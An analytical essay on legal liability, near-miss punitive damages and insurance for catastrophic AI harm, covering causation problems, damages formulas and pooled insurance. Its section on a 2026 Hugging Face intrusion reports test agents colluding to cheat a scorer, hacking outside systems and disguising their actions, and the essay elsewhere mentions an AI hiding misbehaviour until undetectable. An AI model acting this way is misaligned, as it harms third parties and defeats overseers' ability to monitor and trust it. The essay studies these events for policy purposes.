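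Rostron, who used to work for a gun-control group and represented plaintiffs in some of the cases he discusses, would solve this by adjusting each defendant's share for risk. Courts could estimate the risk from test results, expert opinion or data from cases in which investigators identified the product. If investigators had traced a thousand AI-assisted frauds to particular models, courts could use the pattern to divide liability for the untraced ones. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so courts would have to rely on tests and experts. Rostron accepts that his approach does not help plaintiffs who are unsure what kind of thing injured them. It therefore would not help victims who can't show that the poisoner used AI at all.

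Ramakrishnan considers asbestos the most important example in practice. Under ordinary rules, people with cancer would have struggled to win damages from any manufacturer, so courts radically relaxed the proof they required, sometimes without being open about it. Workers had often breathed in fibres from several companies' products, but they could usually name products they had worked with. A similar AI case might involve attackers who spent months consulting five models, all of which the police found on their computers. A court could hold all five developers responsible without deciding how much each model contributed. If there were no computers to examine, the victims would be unable to show that the attackers had used any particular model.

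### Who caused the harm done by a derivative model?

Several careless developers may have contributed to a derivative model. Suppose an attack has a 4% chance of success without AI and a 6% chance with a large company's open-weight model, which refuses the most dangerous requests. An individual removes the refusals, and the chance rises to 10%. If the attackers had no other model, 60% of successful attacks would have failed without the company's release, since the derivative would not exist, but only 40% would have failed without the individual's changes. On these figures, victims could meet the ordinary standard of causation against the company but not against the person who deliberately made the model more dangerous.

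The *Zuchowicz* rule would partly correct this oddity. Removing a model's refusals is careless because it makes the model more likely to help a poisoner, so a jury could infer that the removal helped cause the poisoning. The individual could cite the 40% estimate in reply, but might struggle to find an expert willing to present it.

The company would reply that releasing the original model was not careless. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a developer's model and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed, the university may be liable, but he doubts that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless. A developer can far more easily anticipate that someone will remove its model's refusals.

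Market-share liability is a poor fit for derivative models. A derivative is often more dangerous than the original, so the two are not fungible, and the most dangerous version may have few downloads. The approach used in asbestos cases would fit better if the police could prove that the attackers used both versions.

### When a criminal comes between the developer and the victims

A harm can have more than one factual cause. If neither the poisoner nor the model could have killed anyone alone, both caused the deaths. Courts also look for proximate cause, a close enough connection between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Under the Restatement rule described earlier, a crime does not break that connection if the risk of that crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. A laboratory that was careless because it never tested its model for help with poisons cannot easily argue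 that the poisoner's crime was unrelated.

The defence is stronger when more people stand between the maker and the victim. In *Hamilton*, the New York Court of Appeals stressed that a gun typically passed from its maker to a distributor, a shop and several later owners, and sometimes a thief, before the shooting. Fox also had no evidence of how much the makers' careless marketing had increased his risk, compared with the risk from all the guns in circulation. An open-weight model might pass from a laboratory to a hosting site, then through two people who each retrain it, and finally to a poisoner. The laboratory could point to that chain, and could argue that the victim has no evidence of how much its carelessness added to the risk from all the models in circulation.

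Developers may also say that nobody could have predicted the exact route to the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that when an AI agent injures someone, courts should not accept this defence merely because the causal pathway was novel, complex or obscure. Yao agrees that judging foreseeability in general terms helps to show that the developer had a duty of care, but points out that it does not settle how a court should divide fault between the developer and others involved.

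### Reasons not to test, log or disclose

Developers can foresee these problems of proof, and the choices that protect them from lawsuits may be more dangerous. Ramakrishnan's clearest example is whether to host a model or release its weights. A developer that hosts its model can keep logs connecting it to an attack, but if the developer releases the weights, victims may have no such evidence.

Suppose a start-up's hosted model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 million of harm, and victims could use its logs to prove causation 80% of the time. Under strict liability, the start-up's expected damages would be $160,000. If releasing the weights doubled the risk but reduced the victims' chance of proving causation to 10%, its expected damages would fall to $40,000.

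Under negligence law, releasing a model's weights without a good reason could itself count as careless, and Ramakrishnan thinks this gives developers some incentive to choose the safer option. That incentive is weak if victims can hardly ever trace the harm to a particular model, because courts will then rarely judge the decision to release it.

Liability could also discourage testing. If a developer finds that its model can help someone make a nerve agent and releases it anyway, victims could use the test result to show that the model could have caused the harm and that the developer knew. A jury might then award punitive damages, even under strict liability. A developer that never ran the test can say it did not know, although failing to test may also be careless.

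Ramakrishnan points out that regulators often push the makers of other dangerous products to test them and report the results. Most AI developers face no such pressure. The safety laws in California and New York require large frontier developers to create some of the evidence that plaintiffs would want, even if their lawyers would advise against it. A start-up below the laws' thresholds can choose whether to create this evidence, so the legal reasons for not testing or disclosing should affect it more strongly.

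The start-up has other reasons to keep records. It needs logs to fix faults and bill customers, and business customers may ask for test results before they buy. The biology company could have an innocent reason to delete its records, because drug makers may not want a supplier to store their unreleased designs. Doing so could remove the only record of who had designed a pathogen.

Courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but this rule does not generally require the company to create evidence beforehand. *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) might help victims more. In that case, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them and would have witnessed what happened. The California court made the motel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. If reasonable care includes keeping logs, as Yao proposes,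 a start-up that kept none might have to prove that its model did not cause the catastrophe.

The argument is harder to make against open-weight developers, who have no logs because other people run the model. A court would have to decide that releasing the model in an untraceable form was careless. *Sindell* gives the victims some support, because the court thought that selling a drug with long-delayed effects had played a significant part in making proof unavailable, although it did not blame the companies for the missing records.

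Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to change these incentives. A developer that loses a tort case could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable if they had failed to employ such experts, or if the developer had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the disaster.

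Extra damages would not deter a company that could not pay the ordinary ones. Personal liability might, and the biology company's founders could decide that an outside evaluator would cost them little by comparison. But all these penalties apply only if somebody first wins a case or proves that the developer caused the catastrophe, so a developer whose model nobody can trace would escape them too. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that they could fully offset the incentives that liability creates, and he concludes that the law should require frontier developers to investigate their risks before any harm occurs.

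## Can courts charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened?

Even if victims can prove whose model caused a catastrophe, the developer may have had too little money to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, when a model causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse.

Weil calls a harm "practically non-compensable" if no court could make anybody pay for it. After human extinction, there would be nobody to sue. A smaller disaster might stop the courts from working, and an even smaller one could bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said current liability policies are limited to about $10 billion. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, calculated that this would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, a value that US regulators use. A developer that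 could pay only that much would be judgment-proof against anything larger.

### Weil's formula

Punitive damages are money that courts award beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes using them to "pull forward" the liability that a developer would otherwise escape. Victims of a near miss would receive compensation for their own injuries, plus punitive damages for a share of the expected harm from the catastrophe that did not happen.

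His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and the drug injures them. The people who deployed the system presumably thought it would follow their wishes, but they could not have been sure that any failure would be this limited.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

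S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- **N** is the expected harm, at the time of training or release, from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's own compensation.
- **CT** is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for.
- **EP** measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, EP is 1. If they cut it by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
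- **EA** is the average of this measure across all the payable injuries.

Suppose the trial injured 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm, and deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. N would then be $2 billion. If all the injuries were equally related to the catastrophe, each plaintiff would receive a hundredth of N, or $20 million, in addition to the $100,000.

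The last part of the formula matters when a model causes different kinds of injury. Suppose N is $100 million and the model does $5 million of harm by deceiving people and $5 million through arithmetic mistakes. Precautions against deception would do a lot to prevent the catastrophe (EP = 0.9), but better arithmetic would not (EP = 0.1). The average EP is 0.5, so the victims of deception would share $90 million and the others $10 million.

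### What the award would have to be

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $100 million. If such releases have an even chance of first causing an incident that the developer can pay for, the punitive award after an incident has to be $200 million for the developer's expected payment to equal the expected harm. If the incident did $5 million of actual harm, the punitive damages would be 40 times the compensation. A developer with $20 million could pay at most a tenth of them.

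Weil's formula gives the same $200 million if CT is the harm expected at release. An even chance of $5 million in harm makes CT $2.5 million, so the victims' $5 million is twice CT, and they receive twice N. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT by adding up the harm the system actually did. CT would then be $5 million and the award $100 million, so the developer would expect to pay for only half of the risk. To charge for the full risk, a court would have to use the chance of an incident as it stood before the release.

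### Catastrophes without warning

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce a near miss first, and writes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that developers would have too little incentive to prevent them. He thinks the law could work with few near misses, or none, as long as developers expect that a dangerous model would probably cause an incident they would have to pay for before it caused a catastrophe. Filan replied that ten cases would be better than one, since some victims might not sue and juries vary.

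The rarer the warnings, the larger each award has to be. If only 1 release in 100 first caused an incident whose damages the developer could pay, the award in the example would have to be $10 billion. Most developers could not pay punitive damages that large.

The biology company's model might give little warning. If the police arrest a customer before he finishes making a pathogen, nobody has an injury to sue over. An AI agent that misbehaves in thousands of ordinary tasks is more likely to cause a minor injury first. But a very capable system might wait to misbehave until it could avoid being caught. Weil expects some such systems to try and fail, or to have goals too narrow to make hiding worthwhile.

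### Suppressing only the small incidents

A developer might also stop its model from causing minor injuries without making a catastrophe any less likely. In principle, the formula prevents this from lowering the developer's expected punitive damages. If a filter cut the chance of the $5 million incident from one half to one quarter without changing the catastrophic risk, the award would rise to $400 million, and the developer would still expect to pay $100 million in punitive damages. But if the filter prevented every incident for which a court could award damages, the developer would pay no punitive damages.

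Weil concedes this in comments under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says this is why courts should give heavy weight to how far the same precautions reduce both harms. The formula only partly achieves that, because the weight depends on EP relative to EA. If all of a model's payable injuries had an EP of 0.1, EA would also be 0.1, and the victims would still share the whole of N. The developer would then have a strong reason to prevent injuries that had little to do with the catastrophe.

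### Could a jury estimate the risk?

Weil suggests that specialist evaluators could help juries by examining particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the model was capable of taking it and the chance that the model would do so if it could. If both chances were 1% and the harm was $1 trillion, that route would add $100 million to N. The total would be a minimum, because the evaluators might have missed other routes.

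The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the release. Jurors could use the incident to decide which routes to examine and what the developer should have known, but they should not raise their estimate just because the incident happened.

Experts disagree enormously about such risks. In the example, an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million would support an award of $2 million instead of $200 million. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average. He adds that any safety regulation also requires an estimate of the risk, which regulators have to make earlier and with less information.

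His second reply is persuasive, but awards that are right on average are enough only if the developer can pay them. Suppose juries award $400 million in half of cases and nothing in the rest. The average award is the correct $200 million, but a developer with $300 million can't pay the full $400 million, so it would lose only $150 million on average.

### Limits in existing law

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil describes as much worse than ordinary carelessness. His proposal would allow them even against a developer that had taken reasonable care. He also knows of no precedent for basing an award on harm that never happened.

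Constitutional due process is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would seldom be acceptable. At nine times compensation, the award after the $5 million incident would be $45 million, less than a quarter of what the example requires. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times compensation. He points out that some precedents support high multiples, and thinks a statute might help by giving developers clear notice of what they could owe.

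He doesn't expect courts to make these changes themselves. Shavell and fellow economist A. Mitchell Polinsky argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts have not followed them. A state legislature could remove the recklessness requirement for AI alone, before the first serious incident.

The constitutional limit would mainly benefit developers with money. The $20 million developer could not pay $45 million either.

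### Hanson's simpler formula

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a more mechanical rule in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself until nobody can control it. Hanson reasoned that for every such disaster there would probably be many similar failures that stopped short, so penalising those heavily would also discourage the worst case. Developers would be strictly liable for total damages of

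D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the victims' harm, and lawmakers choose M (a fixed sum) and F (a multiplier above 1). N here is a count of how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, greatly changed values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property.

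With H at $5 million, M at $1 million and F at 2, an incident that met five conditions would cost the developer $192 million. Raising F to 3 would increase this to almost $1.5 billion, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the two. Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree and that Hanson gives them all equal weight. Still, a jury could count conditions more easily than it could estimate a 1 in 10,000 risk, and a developer could better predict the result.

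Hanson's list fits runaway agents much better than misuse. If the biology company's model designed a pathogen at a customer's request, few of the eight conditions might apply, and the damages could be little more than the victims' actual loss.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, rejects Weil's approach because suitable near misses may be hard to find, courts' estimates would vary widely, and the legal change would affect all of tort law. Trout adds that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research.

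He would have the government charge a fee for each training run, based on the uninsurable risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate that risk in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the agency could ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

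In the example, the fee would be $100 million, payable before training began. A developer with only $20 million could not go ahead, so its inability to pay would stop the project instead of protecting the developer from the consequences. The fee also requires no near miss, plaintiff or proof of causation.

Setting an accurate fee would be difficult. Trout criticises the US government's fees for nuclear plants because they depended on power output and so gave operators no reason to run their plants more safely. He recommends basing the AI fee on "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency. That fee would have the same weakness unless it also reflected each developer's precautions. Weil similarly argues against taxing AI models by size, because two models of equal size can differ greatly in safety.

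Trout's fee would apply only above a compute threshold. The adjustment for efficiency might cover some models that current laws miss, but the individual retraining a model at home would pay nothing, and the biology company might also pay nothing.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best available test of these ideas. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did.

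Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, mostly about how to cheat. Those that went on to attack Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Hugging Face would have real but limited losses to claim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

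These are mostly financial losses, which many courts reject in negligence cases. Victims might instead be able to sue under the federal hacking law. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a victim could plausibly argue that OpenAI was reckless to turn off safeguards on a system with a link to the internet. But no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI agent does the hacking. The law provides for compensation and court orders but not punitive damages, which a victim would have to seek through a state claim.

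Some evidence suggests recklessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. A jury might see this as disregard of a known danger or as poor communication.

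It would be harder to show how much worse the incident could have been. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and later to a research cluster at OpenAI. A plaintiff could argue that the agents might have used this access to corrupt models that many other organisations use. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task, and that agents had disguised actions in about 7% of the records examined, though only in small tests.

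OpenAI would answer that the agents were only trying to get a better score. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and the extent of the security breach was outside their remit. Their report is good evidence of what the agents were willing to do, but it contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which helps to show that there was a larger danger, but not how large it was.

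Suppose Hugging Face proved $5 million of loss. N would be $1 billion if an expert put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, but only $1 million if another expert put it at 1 in a million. Hanson's rule would leave less room for argument. The agents met three of its conditions by acting on their own, practising deception and using other people's credentials. With the values used earlier, that would mean damages of $48 million. A jury might also find negligent monitoring and a wide range of tasks, which would raise damages to $192 million.

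The precautions term, EP, is the easiest part of Weil's formula to apply here. It would be high because better isolation and monitoring would have made both this attack and a much worse one less likely.

A court can't award damages unless a victim sues. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. A legal non-profit has sued, claiming that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI considers the suit without merit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

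Large awards for near misses could also make them harder to discover. OpenAI invited the investigators in, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that their report might discourage other companies from doing the same. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Two of them had not noticed and could hardly have sued if Anthropic had kept quiet.

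### If the developer had been small

OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Suppose a company with $20 million had run the same test with such a model and caused the same damage.

Hugging Face might never have found out who was responsible. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model the attackers had used. OpenAI made the connection four days later, after its security monitoring raised an alarm. A small company might have no such monitoring, and if it was below the coverage thresholds, the safety laws in California and New York would not require it to report the incident.

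The evidence would also be expensive to examine. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI supplied free, to examine about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. A plaintiff's lawyer might have to spend a similar sum just to learn what the agents had been trying to do.

Even if Hugging Face sued and won, the award might not have encouraged the right precautions. The release discussed earlier had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 50% chance of a $5 million incident. The table shows what three safeguards would be worth to a developer that expected every victim to sue and win, and courts to apply Weil's formula correctly.

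| What the safeguard halves | Expected harm prevented | Worth to a developer with $500 million | Worth to a developer with $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of catastrophe | $50 million | About $50 million | About $1,000 |
| The chance of the smaller incident | $1.25 million | About $1.25 million | About $5 million |
| Both | $51.25 million | About $51 million | About $5 million |

The richer developer values each safeguard at roughly its value to society. The poorer one would lose everything after an incident whether the award was $200 million or $100 million, so it gains almost nothing by making a catastrophe less likely. But it would pay up to $5 million to avoid the incident itself, four times as much as if it owed only compensation. Near-miss damages would therefore make a small developer safer only where the same precautions prevent both kinds of harm, as better isolation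 would have done at OpenAI. Otherwise, they would mainly encourage it to prevent incidents that might have alerted others to the danger.

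## Could insurance or shared liability cover what a small developer cannot pay?

Large damages after a near miss do little to influence a developer that would go bankrupt anyway. Compulsory insurance would make such a developer pay premiums in advance. A law might require it to hold $1 billion of liability cover before releasing a model. The insurer would have to pay victims up to that amount, so it would have a reason to examine the model, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst.

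Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing enough harm to use up the whole $1 billion of insurance coverage. The insurer would expect to pay out $1 million a year. Insurers call this the pure premium, and add their costs and profit to it. If the catastrophe would do $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $10 million a year. The pure premium covers only a tenth of that, and the insurer has no financial reason to care about the rest.

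### How much cover would change a decision

The developer in earlier examples had $20 million and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. A $1 million safeguard would halve that chance, but without insurance it was worth only $100,000 to the developer. The table shows what happens if the insurer charges the pure premium and gives a discount for using the safeguard.

| Compulsory cover | Premium without the safeguard | Premium with the safeguard | Value of the safeguard to the developer |
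|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $100,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $500 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.6 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5.1 million |

The last column includes the original $100,000, because the developer would still lose its own assets in a disaster that exceeded its cover. Cover of $180 million, less than 2% of the possible harm, would be just enough to make the safeguard worth buying. But even with $1 billion of cover, the developer would not spend $20 million on a precaution that halved the risk, although society would gain $30 million from it.

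This depends on the discount. If the insurer charged every developer the same price, the safeguard would again be worth $100,000 to the developer. The developer would also have less reason to prevent smaller accidents that the policy covered in full. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for this tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

A law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. They would then risk their own money, and no insurer would have to monitor them. But under strict liability, a developer will buy the safeguard only if it has at least $200 million of its own, whereas the pure premium for $180 million of cover is $900,000 with the safeguard in place. A $200 million minimum would exclude the biology company and the individual, however safe their models were.

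### When insurers make people more careful

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but has an obvious interest in the subject. He finds the most potential in rare, large accidents that injure outsiders, who usually can't put pressure on a company the way its customers can. He expects insurers to reliably correct the judgment-proof problem in smaller frontier companies.

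Insurers would give less attention to developers below the coverage thresholds. People in the industry told Trout that insurers devote a disproportionate share of their effort to policies above about $100 million. Small customers get standard terms without the safety audits and technical advice that large customers receive. Competition can weaken insurers' efforts further, because after one insurer has made a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing on safety research can offer that customer a lower price.

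For these reasons, Trout opposes requiring many AI developers and users to carry around $100 million of insurance. Insurers would probably offer it, but they would do little to study the risk beforehand and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. He prefers to require only the few frontier developers to carry $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, including biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure.

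Insurers would be reluctant to sell that much. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at premiums of 6–10% of the limit, and that cover much beyond $500 million would probably be unavailable. He would encourage frontier companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and would threaten to make the insurance industry set up a pool if the companies refused.

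At those prices, $100 million of cover would cost the biology company $6–10 million, up to half of everything it owns. Trout suggests in a footnote that smaller developers' cover could vary with their level of activity, which would make it more affordable. That would suit a start-up whose risk grows with its number of users, but not a company with ten customers, any one of whom might make a pathogen.

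Insurers have sometimes judged rare dangers well. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious reactor core damage about once in 400 years of operation. The leading government report of the time had estimated once in 20,000 years, but later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate. However, insurers did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout concludes that insurers price risks fairly well once they have recognised them.

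Insurers may find it harder to price the difference in risk between AI companies. As Trout reports, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from experience with cyber insurance that insurers will rely on crude measures, such as a company's size and sector. Trout replies that crude pricing still discourages companies from expanding too fast, and that insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack a particular safeguard. His first point is weak for small developers, since a premium based on size would be low for a small company even if its model were dangerous.

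### Insurers pay for liability, not for harm

An insurer bases its premiums on the damages it expects to pay, which may not match the risk of harm. In an earlier example, a start-up that released its model's weights doubled the risk of harm but cut its expected damages by three-quarters. An insurer that estimated those damages accurately would therefore charge the start-up less if it released the weights.

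Trout regards this as the most severe way insurance can fail as regulation. Insurers have sometimes helped customers avoid liability instead of accidents, and he favours strict liability partly because it leaves less to argue about. But the start-up in the example was already strictly liable. Insurance ensures that money is available once victims win, but it doesn't help them trace a model.

Open weights also make insurance less reliable, because people can keep using a model after the developer's policy lapses. Some liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, while others cover incidents that happen during the policy period, however late the claim. Suppose the university laboratory buys a year's cover, releases its model and then lets the policy lapse. If a poisoner uses the model four years later, neither type of policy would pay. A useful law would have to make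 the laboratory buy several years of cover at the time of release, since it could not recall the model if it later stopped paying for insurance.

### The nuclear model

The main precedent for insuring catastrophes is the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The figures in the table come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in July 2025.

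| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The private insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

The owners pay into the second layer only after an accident that exhausts the first. These payments are the same for every reactor in the pool (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the owner of a well-run plant would owe as much per reactor as the owner of the plant that failed. Victims might also have to wait, because the regulations limit each reactor's payment for an accident to $24.7 million a year (eCFR, 2026). Collecting the full amount would take seven calendar years.

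The system has had one major test, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available. This showed that the first layer worked, but it did not test whether reactor owners would pay billions of dollars for a disaster at someone else's reactor.

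American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of cover, or 0.22% of the limit. The same cover would cost roughly 27 to 45 times as much at the AI premium rates that Trout's contacts described.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting this system to developers of frontier models. They would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap total liability and require insurance.

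A liability cap gives developers less than it seems to, because each developer's wealth already limits what it can lose. If the biology company had to carry $1 billion of insurance and the law capped its liability at that amount, 50 times as much money would be at stake as now. Trout adds that without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. Making one party exclusively liable also reduces litigation and the insurance industry's total exposure, because one accident cannot trigger claims on the policies of a developer, its cloud company and its investors all at once.

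Under exclusive liability, the developer of a frontier model might remain the only liable party even after someone else modified it. The person who removed the model's refusals would then owe the poisoner's victims nothing.

The nuclear rules also require much less coverage for small reactors. The eCFR sets the requirement at $1 million for reactors with up to 10 kilowatts of thermal power. For medium-sized reactors, a formula sets the amount based on power and the number of people living nearby, up to $74 million. Only reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity belong to the pool. The lower requirements are reasonable because a small reactor contains less radioactive material, but no equally simple measurement shows how much harm a small AI model could do.

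### What insurers will cover in 2026

Many businesses have had some AI coverage by accident, because their ordinary policies did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick calls this "silent AI" coverage and reports that insurers are moving away from it, sometimes through small changes to definitions that customers may overlook.

The insurance data company Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover injuries to outsiders and damage to their property. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big “I”, quotes the definition of generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". This definition plainly includes the start-up's model,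 and probably a model that designs proteins. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability.

An expert quoted by Big “I” predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the Verisk exclusions immediately, which may have been too confident. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. Courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favour, so a small developer with an old policy might still have some protection. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

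Some in the industry dislike this trend. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Other insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium (Carrier Management, 2026). Munich Re already sells AI cover, as does the start-up Armilla in partnership with the Lloyd's insurance market.

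New AI insurance policies mostly cover ordinary errors. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes insurers testing cover for financial losses from chatbots that invent information. These losses have an identifiable victim and a measurable size, both of which are harder to establish in a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. He concluded in 2025 that the economy was largely uninsured against catastrophes from advanced AI, and exclusions added since then can only have widened that gap.

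Even the largest developers face gaps in their insurance. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the available insurance (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance also did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If a legislature now required every developer to carry $1 billion of catastrophe cover, most small ones would have to stop releasing models because nobody would insure them.

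### Making frontier companies pay for each other

Friedman proposes a form of retrospective payment without an insurer, called "shared residual liability". If a frontier company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier companies would pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The scheme resembles the state funds that pay customers' claims when an insurance company fails.

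Friedman would normally make the responsible company spend all its own money first, so that it could not take risks at its rivals' expense. He allows exceptions, for instance if the company were about to make an important safety discovery. The other companies would have a reason to monitor it, share safety tools and agree on common standards.

There is some evidence that this can work. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators knew that another accident could ruin them all, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. According to Trout, the institute once got a company's top executives dismissed by sending the board and the regulator warnings that the company had ignored. But there were few operators, and their plants were easy to find.

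Friedman writes about frontier companies, so the four imaginary developers would presumably be outside the pool. If the biology company caused $10 billion of harm, its victims would still share $20 million.

Suppose the law brought the biology company into a pool with five frontier companies, which would split the unpaid damages equally. The victims could collect the full $10 billion. The biology company would still lose only its $20 million, so it would still pay at most $100,000 for the $1 million safeguard. But halving the risk would reduce the other members' expected payments by almost $50 million in total, or about $10 million each. Any one of them would gain by buying the safeguard for the biology company.

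That result depends on the frontier companies knowing that the biology company was dangerous. They could not examine thousands of small developers closely and would have no authority over most of them. They might also use their safety standards to keep out competitors. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law, which would make such abuse harder to challenge.

The formula has a weakness similar to that of the coverage thresholds. A small company with a specialised model could be a free rider within the pool. It would owe almost nothing towards other members' accidents, because it uses little computing power and earns little revenue, but its own accidents could cost them billions.

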